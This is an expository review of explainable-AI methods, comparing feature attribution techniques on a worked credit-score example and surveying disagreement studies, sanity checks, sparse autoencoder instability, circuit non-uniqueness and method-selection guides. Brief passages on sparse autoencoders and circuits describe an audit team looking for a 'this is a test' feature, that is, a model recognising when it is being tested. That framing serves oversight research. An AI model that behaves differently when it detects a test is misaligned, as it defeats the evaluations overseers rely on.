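### A credit score with two features

Suppose a credit score depends on $x_1$, the number of years an applicant has spent in their current job, and $x_2$, the number of years since they last missed a payment:

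$$f(x_1, x_2) = \min(x_1, 1) + 0.2\,x_2$$

The first year in the job adds one point to the score, and later years add nothing. Each year without a missed payment adds 0.2. An applicant at (2, 1) scores 1.2, and the reference input, (0, 0), scores 0.

The gradient at (2, 1) is (0, 0.2). A little more time in the job would change nothing, so payment history ranks first.

Integrated Gradients moves in a straight line from (0, 0) to (2, 1). The slope for $x_1$ is 1 along the first half of the line and 0 along the second half, which gives

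$$\mathrm{IG}_1 = 2\int_0^{0.5} 1\,d\alpha = 1, \qquad \mathrm{IG}_2 = \int_0^1 0.2\,d\alpha = 0.2$$

Shapley values give the same result. In their simplest version, any feature not yet known takes its value from the reference input. Learning about the job raises the score from 0 to 1 if it comes first and from 0.2 to 1.2 if it comes second, so the job gets 1. Payment history gets 0.2, and the job now ranks first.

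Both rankings are correct. The gradient measures how a small change from the applicant's current position would affect the score. Integrated Gradients and Shapley values divide the 1.2-point difference between this applicant and the reference applicant among the features. Someone who wants to raise their score needs the gradient, while someone who wants to know where their points came from needs one of the other two methods. But all three are local, post-hoc feature attribution methods, so nobody could learn of this difference from those labels.

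The results also depend on the reference input. If the reference applicant has one year in the job instead of none, Integrated Gradients and Shapley values both give (0, 0.2), the same as the gradient.

LIME's answer depends on which altered inputs it uses. If it removes features by setting them to zero, it produces only four different applicants. The score is exactly linear across those four, so LIME gives (1, 0.2) however it weights them. A variant called C-LIME adds random noise from a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$, then fits a linear model to the results. The weight on $x_1$ is the proportion of altered applicants with less than a year in the job, which is $\Phi(-1/\sigma)$, where $\Phi$ is the standard normal distribution function.

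| Width of neighbourhood ($\sigma$) | Weight on time in job | Weight on payment history |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.02 | 0.2 |
| 1 | 0.16 | 0.2 |
| 2 | 0.31 | 0.2 |
| 5 | 0.42 | 0.2 |

The ranking flips when $\sigma$ is about 1.2. At the wider settings, many of the altered applicants have negative years in the job, so the weights partly reflect applicants who could not exist.

### One formula for eight methods

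Zhang and colleagues' comparison of attribution methods drew on a result by Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022), in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, who showed that eight methods all solve the same kind of problem:

$$g^* = \arg\min_{g \in \mathcal{G}} \; \mathbb{E}_{\xi \sim \mathcal{Z}}\; \ell(f, g, x_0, \xi)$$

Here $f$ is the model, $x_0$ is the input, and $g$ is a simple model from a class $\mathcal{G}$, which is the class of linear models for these eight methods. Random changes $\xi$ to the input are drawn from the neighbourhood $\mathcal{Z}$, and the loss $\ell$ measures how badly $g$ matches $f$ on the changed inputs. Some methods match the model's outputs and others match its gradients. The last column below shows each method applied to the credit score, with $\sigma = 2$ for methods that need a width.

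| Method | Changed inputs | What the linear model matches | Result at (2, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Normal noise, shrinking to nothing | Gradients | (0, 0.2) |
| SmoothGrad | Normal noise | Gradients | (0.31, 0.2) |
| C-LIME | Normal noise | Outputs | (0.31, 0.2) |
| Gradient × Input | Input scaled by a factor just below 1 | Gradients | (0, 0.2) |
| Integrated Gradients | Input scaled by a factor from 0 to 1 | Gradients | (1, 0.2) |
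| LIME | Features switched on and off | Outputs | (1, 0.2) |
| KernelSHAP | Features switched on and off, with different weights | Outputs | (1, 0.2) |
| Occlusion | Features switched one at a time | Outputs | (1, 0.2) |

The division between gradient methods and perturbation methods, which many surveys use, does not predict which methods agree here. C-LIME perturbs inputs and SmoothGrad averages gradients, yet they agree exactly. The gradient and Integrated Gradients both use gradients, but they disagree about which feature matters more.

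The last four methods agree only because the two features do not interact. If the model multiplied them instead, removing either feature from (2, 1) would lower the output from 2 to 0. Occlusion would therefore give each feature a score of 2, while Shapley values and Integrated Gradients would give each a score of 1.

Han and colleagues also proved what they call a no-free-lunch theorem. However well an explanation fits the model $f$ in one neighbourhood, its worst error in some other neighbourhood is at least $d(f, \mathcal{G})$, the worst-case error, over all inputs, of the best simple model in the class $\mathcal{G}$. This bound is zero if $f$ is linear and large if $f$ is very nonlinear.

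In the credit score example, someone who extends the gradient to an applicant with no time in the job would predict a score of 1.2, when the true score is 0.2. Someone who reads the other attribution as half a point per year would predict that six months less in the job lowers the score by 0.25 points, when it doesn't change the score. So it makes no sense to ask for the best explanation without naming a neighbourhood.

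This also affects tests of explanation methods, because the choice of test largely determines which method does best. Han and colleagues explained a neural network that predicts life expectancy from 20 facts about a country. They then altered the features that each method ranked as least important and measured how much the prediction changed. When they replaced those features with zero, LIME, KernelSHAP, occlusion, Integrated Gradients and Gradient × Input did best. When they added random noise instead, SmoothGrad and the plain gradient did best.

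Han and colleagues propose choosing a method that recovers the model's weights when the model is itself linear. On continuous data, the gradient, SmoothGrad and C-LIME do this. The other five methods return each weight multiplied by the input value, though small changes to Integrated Gradients and Gradient × Input would make them recover the weights too. For yes-or-no features, they recommend LIME, KernelSHAP or occlusion.

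The rule is clear, but it favours one kind of question. The features in the credit score are continuous, so the rule would select methods like the gradient even for an applicant who wanted to know where the 1.2 points came from. Multiplying each weight by its input answers that question well. The user also has to choose the width of the neighbourhood, and changing it was enough to flip C-LIME's ranking. The framework does not cover some popular methods, including DeepLIFT.

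A finer taxonomy could do better than the usual axes. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* sorts methods by five mathematical choices, including the reference input, the path, the distribution of perturbations and the value function, which defines what it means for a feature to be absent. SHAP can fill in an absent feature with values from background data, or with values that are likely given the known features. The two versions are guaranteed to agree only when the features are independent. *GRANITE* (2026) also traces disagreements to dependence and interactions between features, and searches for regions of the data where explanations agree.

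Classifying methods by these five choices would have separated the gradient from Integrated Gradients in advance. But such a scheme is much closer to a specification of each method than to an overview of the field, and a bank would still have to work out which choices suit its applicant's question.

### What SHAP and Integrated Gradients cannot show

Some people use attributions to predict what a model will do if a feature changes. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022), which Chaszczewicz cites, proves that SHAP and Integrated Gradients can be no better than guessing at this. The proof covers every method that is both linear and complete, where "complete" means that the method's scores add up to the change in output.

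Suppose a user sees only the attribution and must decide which of two ways the model behaves near the input, such as whether its output rises or falls as a feature increases. Let specificity be the user's chance of being right when the first answer is true, and sensitivity the chance when the second is true, each for the least favourable model. For any complete and linear method,

$$\text{specificity} + \text{sensitivity} \le 1$$

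A user who ignores the explanation and tosses a coin already gets 0.5 + 0.5 = 1.

The theorem requires that the feature can vary continuously around the input, and that the reference data include values outside the small range the user is asking about. The class of models must also be rich enough to combine any behaviour near the input with bends elsewhere. Neural networks of moderate size usually meet this last condition.

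The proof constructs models that differ in exactly the way the user cares about but have the same attribution. The credit score again makes this easy to see. Here are three possible rules for time in the job:

- The score rises by 1 in the first year, then stays flat.
- The score stays at 0 for the first year, then rises by 1 a year.
- The score rises by 2 in the first year, then falls by 1 a year.

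Each rule gives 0 points at the start and 1 point after two years, so SHAP and Integrated Gradients give time in the job an attribution of 1 under all three rules. But staying longer would make no difference under the first rule, help under the second and hurt under the third.

Users can avoid the theorem's limits in several ways besides using simple models. The gradient reliably shows the effect of a sufficiently small change. A user may also know something about the model or its training that rules out the cases the theorem depends on. Anyone who can query the model can also test the change directly. For a model whose output never changes faster than its input, Bilodeau and colleagues give a formula for the number of queries needed to detect whether a 5% change in one feature can move the output by 1%. Five random queries would detect it about 92% of the time, with no false alarms. With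 ten features that can change together, a similar guarantee takes roughly 20,000 queries.

The theorem is about the worst case, so the methods might do better on real models. Bilodeau and colleagues checked this by training ten networks on each of five tabular datasets and three image datasets. SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to random guessing in almost every experiment, both at predicting the effect of increasing a feature's value and at finding features that the model ignored. Gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on tabular data, but no method did much better than chance on images.

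*Local Additive Feature Attribution* misreads the theorem as proof that methods must disagree. SHAP and Integrated Gradients agree exactly on all three rules for time in the job, yet the applicant cannot learn from either whether to stay. Agreement between two methods is therefore weak evidence that either one answers the user's question.

The theoretical paper *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025) argues that a single local explanation of a complex model doesn't support firm conclusions about the model's decision rule unless the developer also vouches that the rule is simple or that the explanation is locally stable. It also argues that current methods of this kind would probably not be appropriate under the EU's AI Act.

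### How often explanations disagree in practice

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists who used explanation methods at work. Of these, 22 almost always used several methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. They cared about which features ranked highest, in what order, and whether each counted for or against the prediction. All but one thought the raw numbers from different methods could not be compared.

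Krishna and colleagues turned these answers into six measures of agreement. Four compare the top few features in two explanations:

- Feature agreement is the proportion of top features that the explanations share.
- Rank agreement counts a shared feature only if it has the same rank in both.
- Sign agreement counts it only if it has the same sign in both.
- Signed rank agreement requires both.

The other two compare the order of a chosen set of features, either through a rank correlation or by checking every pair.

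"The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning" compares LIME, KernelSHAP, the gradient, Gradient × Input, SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients on criminal-justice records from COMPAS, German credit applications, news articles and photographs. The six methods often disagreed, and disagreement tended to be worse for more complex models and for data with more features. On the news articles, most pairs of methods had a rank agreement below 0.1.

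On the COMPAS data, four gradient-based methods split into two pairs. The gradient agreed strongly with SmoothGrad, and Gradient × Input agreed strongly with Integrated Gradients, but the two pairs disagreed strongly with each other. The pairs match the neighbourhoods in Han and colleagues' table, where the first pair adds noise and the second rescales the input. This split does not always hold, since Gradient × Input agreed with the plain gradient on the two-feature credit score.

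The type of data changed the pattern again. On photographs, LIME and KernelSHAP had a rank correlation of 0.90 when they scored whole regions of the image. Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad, which scored individual pixels, had a correlation of 0.001.

In a separate online study, 25 people, about half of them from universities and half from companies, compared pairs of explanations of COMPAS predictions. They said that the explanations mostly or completely disagreed in 68% of cases. When they saw a disagreement they chose KernelSHAP about two-thirds of the time it was an option, and Gradient × Input only 7% of the time. Their reasons fell into three main groups:

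- One method seemed better in general, for example because it had better theory behind it or was more recent (33%).
- One explanation matched their intuition better (32%).
- LIME and SHAP suit tabular data (23%).

Choosing by category, as in the last reason, rules out the gradient methods but cannot settle a disagreement between LIME and SHAP. Relying on intuition is riskier, because people often want an explanation to find out whether a model is doing something they did not expect.

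Krishna and colleagues also report that 86% of responses about everyday work described either an arbitrary rule of thumb or no way of resolving disagreements. This figure comes from only 14 people, so it is weak evidence about practitioners in general. Krishna and colleagues treat disagreement mainly as a problem to resolve by picking one explanation. That is sometimes right, but the applicant with two years in the job has no reason to pick between the gradient and Integrated Gradients before deciding what to ask.

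*On the Disagreement in Perturbation-based xAI* (2026) examines models that detect floods in radar images. It points out that a single method's results can vary with its settings and reference input, and that methods can agree and still all be wrong. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) keeps the method fixed and varies the model. It finds that SHAP can give different attributions for models that make the same predictions. This need not be a fault in SHAP, since two models can reach the same answer in different ways. But it means that the explanation a bank gives a refused applicant may depend on which of several equally accurate models the bank chose.

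### Checking whether a method depends on the model

Disagreement alone cannot show whether one of the methods is broken. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, 2018) looked for broken methods with the heat-map test that Chaszczewicz describes, which uses random weights and shuffled labels. They randomised the weights in stages, starting at the output layer.

Only the plain gradient and GradCAM, which uses gradients at the network's last convolutional layer, fully passed. Guided Backprop failed, and so did a method that combines it with GradCAM. Guided Backprop computes the plain gradient but discards negative values on the way back through the network. It has the same position as the plain gradient on every basic axis, but its maps hardly changed when the researchers randomised the weights. The maps looked much like the output of an edge detector, which finds outlines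 in a picture without using a trained model.

Integrated Gradients was harder to judge. A bird remained visible in its maps after Adebayo and colleagues randomized much of the network, because the method multiplies gradients by the input. Someone looking only at the picture could easily have missed that the signs of the scores had changed. With signs included, the rank correlation with the original map fell to about zero.

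Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, objected that these results depend on the images. If an image contains only a handwritten digit, the map for a random network might highlight the digit because nothing else is there, and the map for a trained network should highlight it too. Similar maps would then reveal little about the method.

They designed tasks with a more specific right answer. One task placed two photographs side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only one photograph determined the label. Guided Backprop now highlighted the relevant photograph for the trained network and both photographs for the random one. The plain gradient did the same, so both methods passed.

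This shows that Guided Backprop is not always insensitive to the model. The original failures still matter, because many users have ordinary photographs with one main object, and on those the map may look the same whatever the network has learned. Yona and Greenfeld accept that nobody should use a method that ignores the model, but their deeper worry is that the check may be too easy to help people choose among the methods that pass it. They suggest comparing methods on particular tasks instead. Researchers still use the original check. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025), for example, applies it to the maps from a new image classifier.

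### Different features from different random seeds

The same mechanistic method can give different answers about the same model, which is a version of this problem that no taxonomy could show. Training a sparse autoencoder starts from random numbers determined by a setting called the seed. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained pairs of autoencoders that differed only in their seeds, then matched each feature in one with the closest feature in the other. They counted a feature as shared if the match was close in both the part that detects features and the part that reconstructs activations from them.

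The two autoencoders shared 42% of their features when trained on a small language model, Pythia 160M, and 30% when trained on Llama 3 8B, where the autoencoders were larger. Larger autoencoders overlapped less, and longer training increased the overlap. Some older designs were more consistent than the newer one used in most of the experiments. After nine runs on Pythia, about 35% of the features in a typical autoencoder had no counterpart in any of the others.

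People could make sense of many of the unshared features. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases and had no good match in the other autoencoder. Paulo and Belrose conclude that a sparse autoencoder gives a useful way to divide up a model's activations, not a complete list of the features the model uses.

If the audit team finds no "this is a test" feature in one autoencoder, that is poor evidence that the model cannot recognise tests, because an autoencoder trained with a different random seed might have had one.

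More recent results are more encouraging. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2. On average, a feature reappeared in about 75% of the other runs, though this figure is not directly comparable with the earlier ones because the model and matching rule differed. Most features reappeared in either nearly every run or almost none. Removing the stable features harmed the reconstruction and the model's predictions far more than removing four times as many unstable ones. The unstable features were more often about spelling, punctuation and fragments of words.

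Individually, the unstable features seldom reappeared, but together they covered much the same region of the activation space in each run, so they were not just noise. A team could train several autoencoders and give more weight to the features that recur. But the unstable features also tended to be active less often, so the team might discount a rare and important feature.

This check is needed even when an autoencoder performs well. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) warns that an autoencoder's functional behaviour does not guarantee that its features are reproducible. Plausible feature descriptions do not guarantee this either. Gerasimov and colleagues cite a finding by Heap and colleagues that autoencoders trained on language models with random weights can still yield plausible descriptions, much like the heat maps that looked sensible on random networks.

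### Many circuits for one behaviour

Méloux and colleagues fixed one trained network, one behaviour and one standard of success, then counted how many explanations met the standard. With these fixed, neither vague questions from users nor randomness in training could account for any disagreement between the explanations.

Their main example is a tiny network with two hidden layers of three neurons each. It computes XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. XOR can be built from simpler logical steps in several ways. One is to check that at least one input is true and that they are not both true. Another is to check whether the first is true without the second, or the second without the first.

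The researchers first tested every possible circuit in the network and found 85 that reproduced the behaviour perfectly on their own. These circuits had an average of about 536 consistent interpretations each, or more than 45,000 explanations in total. The researchers then searched the network for two candidate algorithms. Both passed every intervention test, with 159 different mappings across the two.

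As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and no network had exactly one. Training a network on several logical tasks at once reduced the number of explanations, but only up to about four tasks. Preferring simpler circuits did not single out one explanation either.

Two circuits that place different algorithms in different neurons conflict, because both are explanations of how the same network does the same job. The gradient and Integrated Gradients do not conflict in this way, because they describe different things about the credit score and both descriptions can be true.

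The networks in these experiments are very small, and nobody can list every circuit in a large language model. The largest network the researchers tested distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, and its last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits. Méloux and colleagues accept that the problem might be smaller in real language models, but they think anyone who believes this should explain why.

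They also question whether an explanation has to be unique. Someone who only wants to predict or control a model may be content with any explanation that lets them do so reliably. Suppose the audit team finds two circuits for test recognition, and both correctly predict how the model behaves when the team suppresses the "this is a test" signal. The team can act on that prediction without knowing which circuit is right. If the circuits predict different behaviour on prompts the team has not tried, the team should run those prompts before relying on either circuit.

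## How do practitioners choose methods, and do selection guides help?

Few studies have asked practitioners how they choose explanation methods, and those studies are small. They suggest that practitioners often give more weight to convenience and popularity than to evidence that a method works. Several research teams have written selection guides, but none has published a direct test of whether its guide helps people choose better.

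### Convenience and popularity

The most recent evidence is a survey that Moshkovitz and colleagues published in July 2026 alongside their analysis of XAI papers. Of the 43 respondents, nine had used only models that are interpretable by design. The main results cover the other 34, who had used post-hoc methods. About 71% of the 34 worked in academia and 18% in industry, so most of these practitioners were researchers. Moshkovitz and colleagues do not explain how they recruited respondents, beyond thanking a colleague for help with outreach.

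Each respondent described a recent project. Feature attribution was by far the most common class of method, used by 70.6% of respondents, who named 16 different techniques within it. Moshkovitz and colleagues accept that some of this variety may be reasonable, because respondents had different tasks. They also asked why respondents had picked a specific method within its class, and allowed more than one answer.

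| Reason for choosing the method | Share of the 34 respondents |
|---|---|
| Easy to implement or well documented | 52.9% |
| Popular | 47.1% |
| Backed by rigorous research and testing | 29.4% |
| User-friendly interface for the end user | 23.5% |

The survey question was about choosing between specific methods, such as LIME and SHAP, rather than between types of explanation, such as feature attribution and counterfactuals. Someone could choose counterfactuals because an applicant wants to know what to change, then pick a particular counterfactual method because it has good documentation. The four answers didn't include suitability for the task, so the survey can't show how often people chose a method for that reason.

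Choosing a method within a class by convenience is still risky, because two feature attribution methods can rank the same features in opposite orders. A popular method has a small advantage, since other people have probably found the bugs in its code, but its popularity is not evidence that it answers the user's question.

Of the 34 respondents, 15 (44.1%) did not know how to check the quality of an explanation, while eight (23.5%) did not know which method to choose. People who cannot check an explanation will struggle to learn from a poor choice of method. Only 35.3% of respondents had used a quantitative measure of correctness, and 11.8% had run a user study. Another 14.7% had not checked at all, and assumed the explanations were correct because they matched expectations.

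Most respondents still said the method had helped with their goals, about 44% significantly and another 32% moderately. Moshkovitz and colleagues warn that people who found explanations useful may have been more willing to answer. They also cite earlier research in which practitioners were enthusiastic about explanations they misunderstood or misused.

The experts on language processing in *Adoption of Explainable Natural Language Processing* (Dhaini, Müller and colleagues, 2025) sounded less satisfied. The researchers contacted 94 people and interviewed 15, ten from industry and five from universities. Only four said the methods they used were sufficient for their goals. Eight mentioned SHAP, seven LIME, and six gradient-based methods.

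This is consistent with the survey, because a method can help without being sufficient. Interviewees also had similar complaints. They found it hard to evaluate explanations and had no benchmarks for comparing the results of different methods. Some struggled with poorly maintained software, which may be one reason ease of implementation matters so much.

For *Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment*, Bhatt, Xiang and colleagues (2019) interviewed roughly thirty people at about twenty organisations about how they used explanations. Around twenty separate interviews covered teams that did not yet use explanation tools. *How to choose an Explainability Method?* (Vermeire, Laugel and colleagues, 2021) summarises the main finding: machine-learning engineers were the main users, and they used explanations ad hoc to sanity-check their own models. One reason was that organisations had no framework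 for making decisions about explanations.

The 2026 survey suggests this has not changed much. About 62% of respondents had produced explanations for machine-learning researchers and practitioners, compared with 29% for non-experts, and only 9% named regulatory compliance as a goal. The bank that must explain a refusal to an applicant is therefore unusual in this evidence.

Samples this small can show that a problem exists and suggest why, but not how common it is. Even if the 34 survey respondents had been a random sample, the 95% confidence interval for the share who chose a method for ease of implementation would run from about 36% to 70%. Only two more respondents cited ease than popularity, while eight more cited ease than research backing. The larger gap is more convincing, but it is still little evidence about banks or safety auditors. Dhaini and colleagues similarly warn against generalising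 from their percentages.

The agreement between the studies matters more than any single percentage. Three teams questioned different people over several years, and all of them found that people lacked a systematic way to choose or check explanations. But all three teams relied on what people said about their work and did not watch them choose.

### A refused loan in a question tree

One remedy is to turn a taxonomy into a series of questions. *One Explanation Does Not Fit All* (Arya, Bellamy and colleagues, 2019) does this for AI Explainability 360, an open-source toolkit from IBM Research that then contained eight explanation methods. The paper's taxonomy is a small decision tree. Each path ends in one or more of the toolkit's methods, or in a question mark if the toolkit has none of that kind.

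Arya and colleagues illustrate the tree with a bank that already has a complex system for approving loans. In their example the applicant uses the tree, though they expect a data scientist would usually answer on the applicant's behalf. An applicant who wants to know why the bank refused a loan and what to change would follow this path.

| Choice | Answer | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Static or interactive explanation? | Static | A single explanation is enough |
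| Explain the data or the model? | Model | The applicant is asking about a decision |
| Local or global? | Local | Only this refusal matters to the applicant |
| Self-explaining model or post-hoc explanation? | Post-hoc | The bank has already built its model |
| Explain by samples or by features? | Features | The applicant wants an explanation based on their own profile |

The path ends at the Contrastive Explanations Method (CEM). CEM finds a minimal set of features that are enough to produce the decision, and the features that must be absent for the decision to stand. For a refused applicant, an absent feature might be a long record of repaying loans on time.

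Other people at the bank get different methods. A loan officer who wants to check an approval would choose samples at the last step and reach ProtoDash, which finds similar applicants in the data. An executive who wants to know whether the model is generally reasonable would choose a global explanation, then a surrogate, and reach ProfWeight, which uses a complex neural network to improve a simpler model that people can read.

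The tree works well in this example, but it would not help the bank that can only query a supplier's model. The toolkit's version of CEM belongs to a group of methods that generally need access to a model's internals. None of the tree's five choices covers access, so the bank would arrive at a method it could not run. The toolkit's software already separates methods that need internal access from those that don't, so the developers could have added a question about access to the tree.

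The last step is also too coarse. Arya and colleagues put LIME, SHAP and counterfactual explanations on the same branch as CEM. This caused no difficulty in 2019, when the toolkit offered only CEM and a variant for images on that branch. But the toolkit later added LIME and SHAP, which estimate what counted towards a decision rather than what would change it, so the same five answers now fit both kinds of method.

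A list of questions from a large financial institution separates them better. In a follow-up paper two years later, Arya, Bellamy and colleagues (2021), in *AI Explainability 360*, describe how the institution's data scientists wanted to answer four questions about each model:

- Which features generally matter most to the model? (ProfWeight, or one of two methods that learn simple rules)
- Which features drove this decision? (LIME or SHAP)
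- Which minimal changes to the features would alter the decision? (CEM or its variant for images)
- Do similar inputs get the same decision? (ProtoDash)

The refused applicant's question is almost word for word the third on this list, so the bank could skip the tree, but it would still have to check whether it had the access CEM needs. However, the fit between questions and methods is less impressive because Arya and colleagues learned that the toolkit had inspired some of the questions.

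### Describing methods and needs in more detail

A longer description of each method could fill the gaps in a short tree. *Explainability Fact Sheets* (Sokol and Flach, 2019) proposes that every explanation method come with a standard sheet. The sheet has 36 entries in five groups: what the method can be applied to, how people interact with it, how usable its explanations are, how safe it is, and how researchers have validated it.

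Several entries apply to the refused loan. One covers the kinds of model a method works on, and another covers whether it relies on the model's predictions or its internal parameters, which would have alerted the bank to its problem with CEM. The entry on actionability covers whether an applicant can act on the explanation. Sokol and Flach point out that an applicant can pay off a loan but cannot change their age.

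The safety entries cover an issue that most taxonomies omit. If a model makes its decisions by exact thresholds, a counterfactual is likely to reveal them. Someone who collected enough explanations might be able to copy the model or game it. A supplier that treats its model as a trade secret might therefore allow the bank to tell applicants only that they need a "slightly higher" income. That would protect the model but make the explanation less useful to the applicant.

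Sokol and Flach also want the sheets to separate an algorithm from the software that implements it, since software can lose properties the algorithm has in theory. They filled in a sheet for LIME as an example. Other researchers had found that LIME's explanations were unstable, and Sokol and Flach think a list like theirs could have prevented some of these problems. That is plausible, but after reading the list, a developer would also have had to run the relevant checks.

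The sheets do not show which entries matter most. Sokol and Flach acknowledge that many of the properties conflict and that their importance often depends on the application. A bank comparing SHAP with counterfactuals would have to read 72 entries across two sheets and still decide how to weigh them.

Vermeire and colleagues, some of whom worked at the insurer AXA, object that such sheets don't separate what a method does from what a person needs. "Privacy", for example, could mean hiding the model's logic, hiding certain features or protecting other customers' data. A general entry on privacy may be too vague to use, and one written for a particular case may not apply to others.

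One approach uses an "ID card" to record a method's technical properties, such as the models it works on, whether it needs training data, and whether its results vary at random. A second card records the needs of the person who will receive the explanation, and a questionnaire helps the data scientist fill it in.

In the loan case, the applicant would ask for an explanation of one decision and for realistic ways to change it. The bank would add that it can't disclose the model's logic. The questionnaire separates "which features contributed the most" from "how to change the decision", which the last step of the question tree does not do.

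The data scientist then has to match the needs to the ID cards. Vermeire and colleagues argue that no general rule connects the two, because one property can serve several needs and one need can depend on several properties. They leave the matching to an expert, who should write down the reasons for the choice and any drawbacks. That record would help someone who later wanted to challenge the bank's choice, but the hardest step still depends on a person who already knows the methods well.

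Speith proposes a searchable database in which people could sort and compare methods by the categories of his combined taxonomy. They could look up, for instance, methods that display feature relevance visually. A decision tree would lead people to suitable entries. Unlike Arya and colleagues, he would let the same question appear at several points in the tree, so different purposes could lead to the same method. He also suggests separate trees for different fields, since some methods may be unsuitable where lives are at stake.

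Any weakness in the taxonomy would also affect the database. For example, a search for feature relevance would return both SHAP and counterfactuals, the same ambiguity as in the question tree. Speith's 2022 paper proposed both the database and the tree as future work.

### Use is not evidence of better choices

To test a guide fairly, researchers would first decide what counts as a good choice of method. They would then give similar people the same cases, let only half use the guide, and compare the methods they chose. None of the papers that present the question tree, the fact sheets, the needs cards or the proposed database reports a test like this.

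AI Explainability 360 has the most evidence behind it, but most of that evidence is about how widely the toolkit is used. By September 2021, people had downloaded it 26,218 times from the main repository of Python software, and an independent open-source foundation had adopted it. Neither fact shows that people who downloaded it used the question tree, let alone that the tree improved their choices.

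Arya and colleagues also describe several projects with measurable results. In one, a semiconductor manufacturer wanted to predict chip quality and understand how to improve its process. ProfWeight raised the performance of a small decision tree by about 13%. After engineers used the results to control some factors more tightly, the number of wafers within specification rose by 1.3%. This is a good sign that the explanation was useful, though there was no comparison group. The project provides little evidence about the question tree, because the engineers had asked for a decision tree from the start.

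In another project, a company used a model to sort customer complaints into a few hundred categories. Experts judged about 80% of CEM's explanations of the model's mistakes reasonable, compared with 40% for an earlier method that resembled LIME. So the choice of method can greatly affect how reasonable explanations seem to people, though an explanation can seem reasonable without being faithful to the model. Arya and colleagues also do not report that the question tree led the team to CEM.

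The developers also entered a competition run by FICO, a credit-scoring company, in which data scientists had to predict a model's output from its explanation. Their entry had only two rules, with three conditions each. It won first place with 72% accuracy, compared with about 74% for the best models. This supports Rudin's case for simple models in lending, but it is a weak test of the toolkit's guidance because the toolkit's own developers chose the method.

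There is less evidence for the other guides. Sokol and Flach hoped to validate and revise their list using feedback from its users. Vermeire and colleagues had refined their questionnaire on real cases and were interviewing more people. They planned to recommend a method for each case and discuss it with the person who needed the explanation. Those discussions could show whether people accept the recommendations, but not whether the recommendations are better than what a data scientist would have chosen without them. Speith's database and tree were still only proposals, and the paper contains no test of either.

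If the 2026 survey is roughly right about why people choose methods, a toolkit may influence those choices mainly by making some methods easy to run. AI Explainability 360 gives its methods a common programming interface, similar to one many data scientists already know. Adding a method to a popular toolkit might therefore change more choices than adding a question to a selection guide's decision tree. This would improve choices only if the toolkit's developers had selected its methods well.

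### A method library for an AI agent

The newest guide is for a system of AI agents presented in *Mechanist*, a paper from August 2026. The system proposes hypotheses about how models work, runs experiments and checks the results. For the experiments, an agent selects from a library of 32 methods in eleven families. The library describes each family's strengths, limitations and suitable uses. For each method, it provides code, instructions, common ways the method can fail and possible adjustments.

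Four of the families are especially relevant to the audit team.

| Family | Strength | Limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Magnitude analysis, which ranks parts of a network by quantities such as the size of their activations | Needs no extra training | A large value does not show that the behaviour depends on that part |
| Probing | Allows comparisons between layers | Information that a probe can read may have no causal role |
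| Gradient detection, which ranks parts by how sensitive the output is to them | Needs only a few backward passes | Can miss effects that later computation cancels or amplifies |
| Causal attribution, which includes activation patching | Tests directly whether a part is necessary or sufficient | Exact interventions can be expensive |

These notes also suggest an order of work, which filtering methods by category cannot provide. A team can use magnitudes or gradients to shortlist candidates, then test them by activation patching. It should follow up a successful probe with an intervention.

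The families are as mixed as those in many XAI surveys. Most are techniques, but one contains only SHAP, and another is defined by the kind of model it applies to. This probably does little harm, since the agent can rely on the notes as well as the family names.

*Mechanist* also comes closest to testing whether a guide improves choices. The researchers gave three AI systems the main claims of 16 recent interpretability papers, without access to the papers, and had each system design and run experiments to test the claims. The systems were Mechanist, Claude Code (Anthropic's general-purpose coding agent), and AI Scientist (an earlier system for automated research).

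Three human experts gave Mechanist 83.3% for experimental design. Across the four areas they scored, they rated it about 9% to 13% higher than Claude Code and 31% to 38% higher than AI Scientist. Two language models acting as judges also ranked Mechanist first, but by smaller margins.

The design score partly measures how well a system chooses methods. It covers whether the methods suit the claim and whether the system tests causal claims with real interventions, but also controls, measures of success, tuning of settings and label quality. The paper does not score method choice separately, so a system could gain points for better controls while choosing the same methods as its rivals.

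In one of the researchers' examples, a steering experiment, Mechanist used the technique that the experiment called for, while Claude Code substituted another. Mechanist's behavior there looks more like following a specification than choosing well. Mechanist also set the strength of its interventions using separate data, while Claude Code used a fixed strength. Setting the strength this way is an advantage, and about a quarter of the respondents to the 2026 survey had trouble choosing a method's settings. But it concerns how to use a method after choosing it.

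Mechanist differs from Claude Code in more than its library. For example, one of its agents checks the experiments, and another can send them back for revision. The researchers tested how much their database of earlier studies contributed by removing it and seeing how the hypotheses changed, but their main evaluation has no similar test for the method library. Repeating the 16 experiments without the library, and scoring the choice of method separately, would show how much the library helps.

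## Does testing explanations on the user's task guide choice better?

An organisation can test several methods with the people who need explanations and keep whichever helps them most, instead of relying on a method's category or documentation. Two methods from the same category can get different results in this test. The test can also show that people do just as well with no explanation, an option that taxonomies leave out.

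### Three levels of evaluation

Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) set out the standard version of this position in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*. They begin by arguing that explanations matter when nobody can fully specify what they want from a system. A bank, for example, may want its loan model to be fair without being able to list every kind of unfairness in advance. Systems that sort letters by postal code do not need explanations, because mistakes do little harm or because long use has shown that the system works.

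They distinguish three levels of evaluation, which the table applies to the refused loan.

| Level | Participants | Task | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Application-grounded | Intended users | The real task | Refused applicants act on the explanation, and the bank records who later gets a loan |
| Human-grounded | Lay people | A simplified task | Volunteers read a refused application and an explanation, then pick a change that would reverse the decision |
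| Functionally grounded | None | A formal measure | A program counts the features that each explanation mentions |

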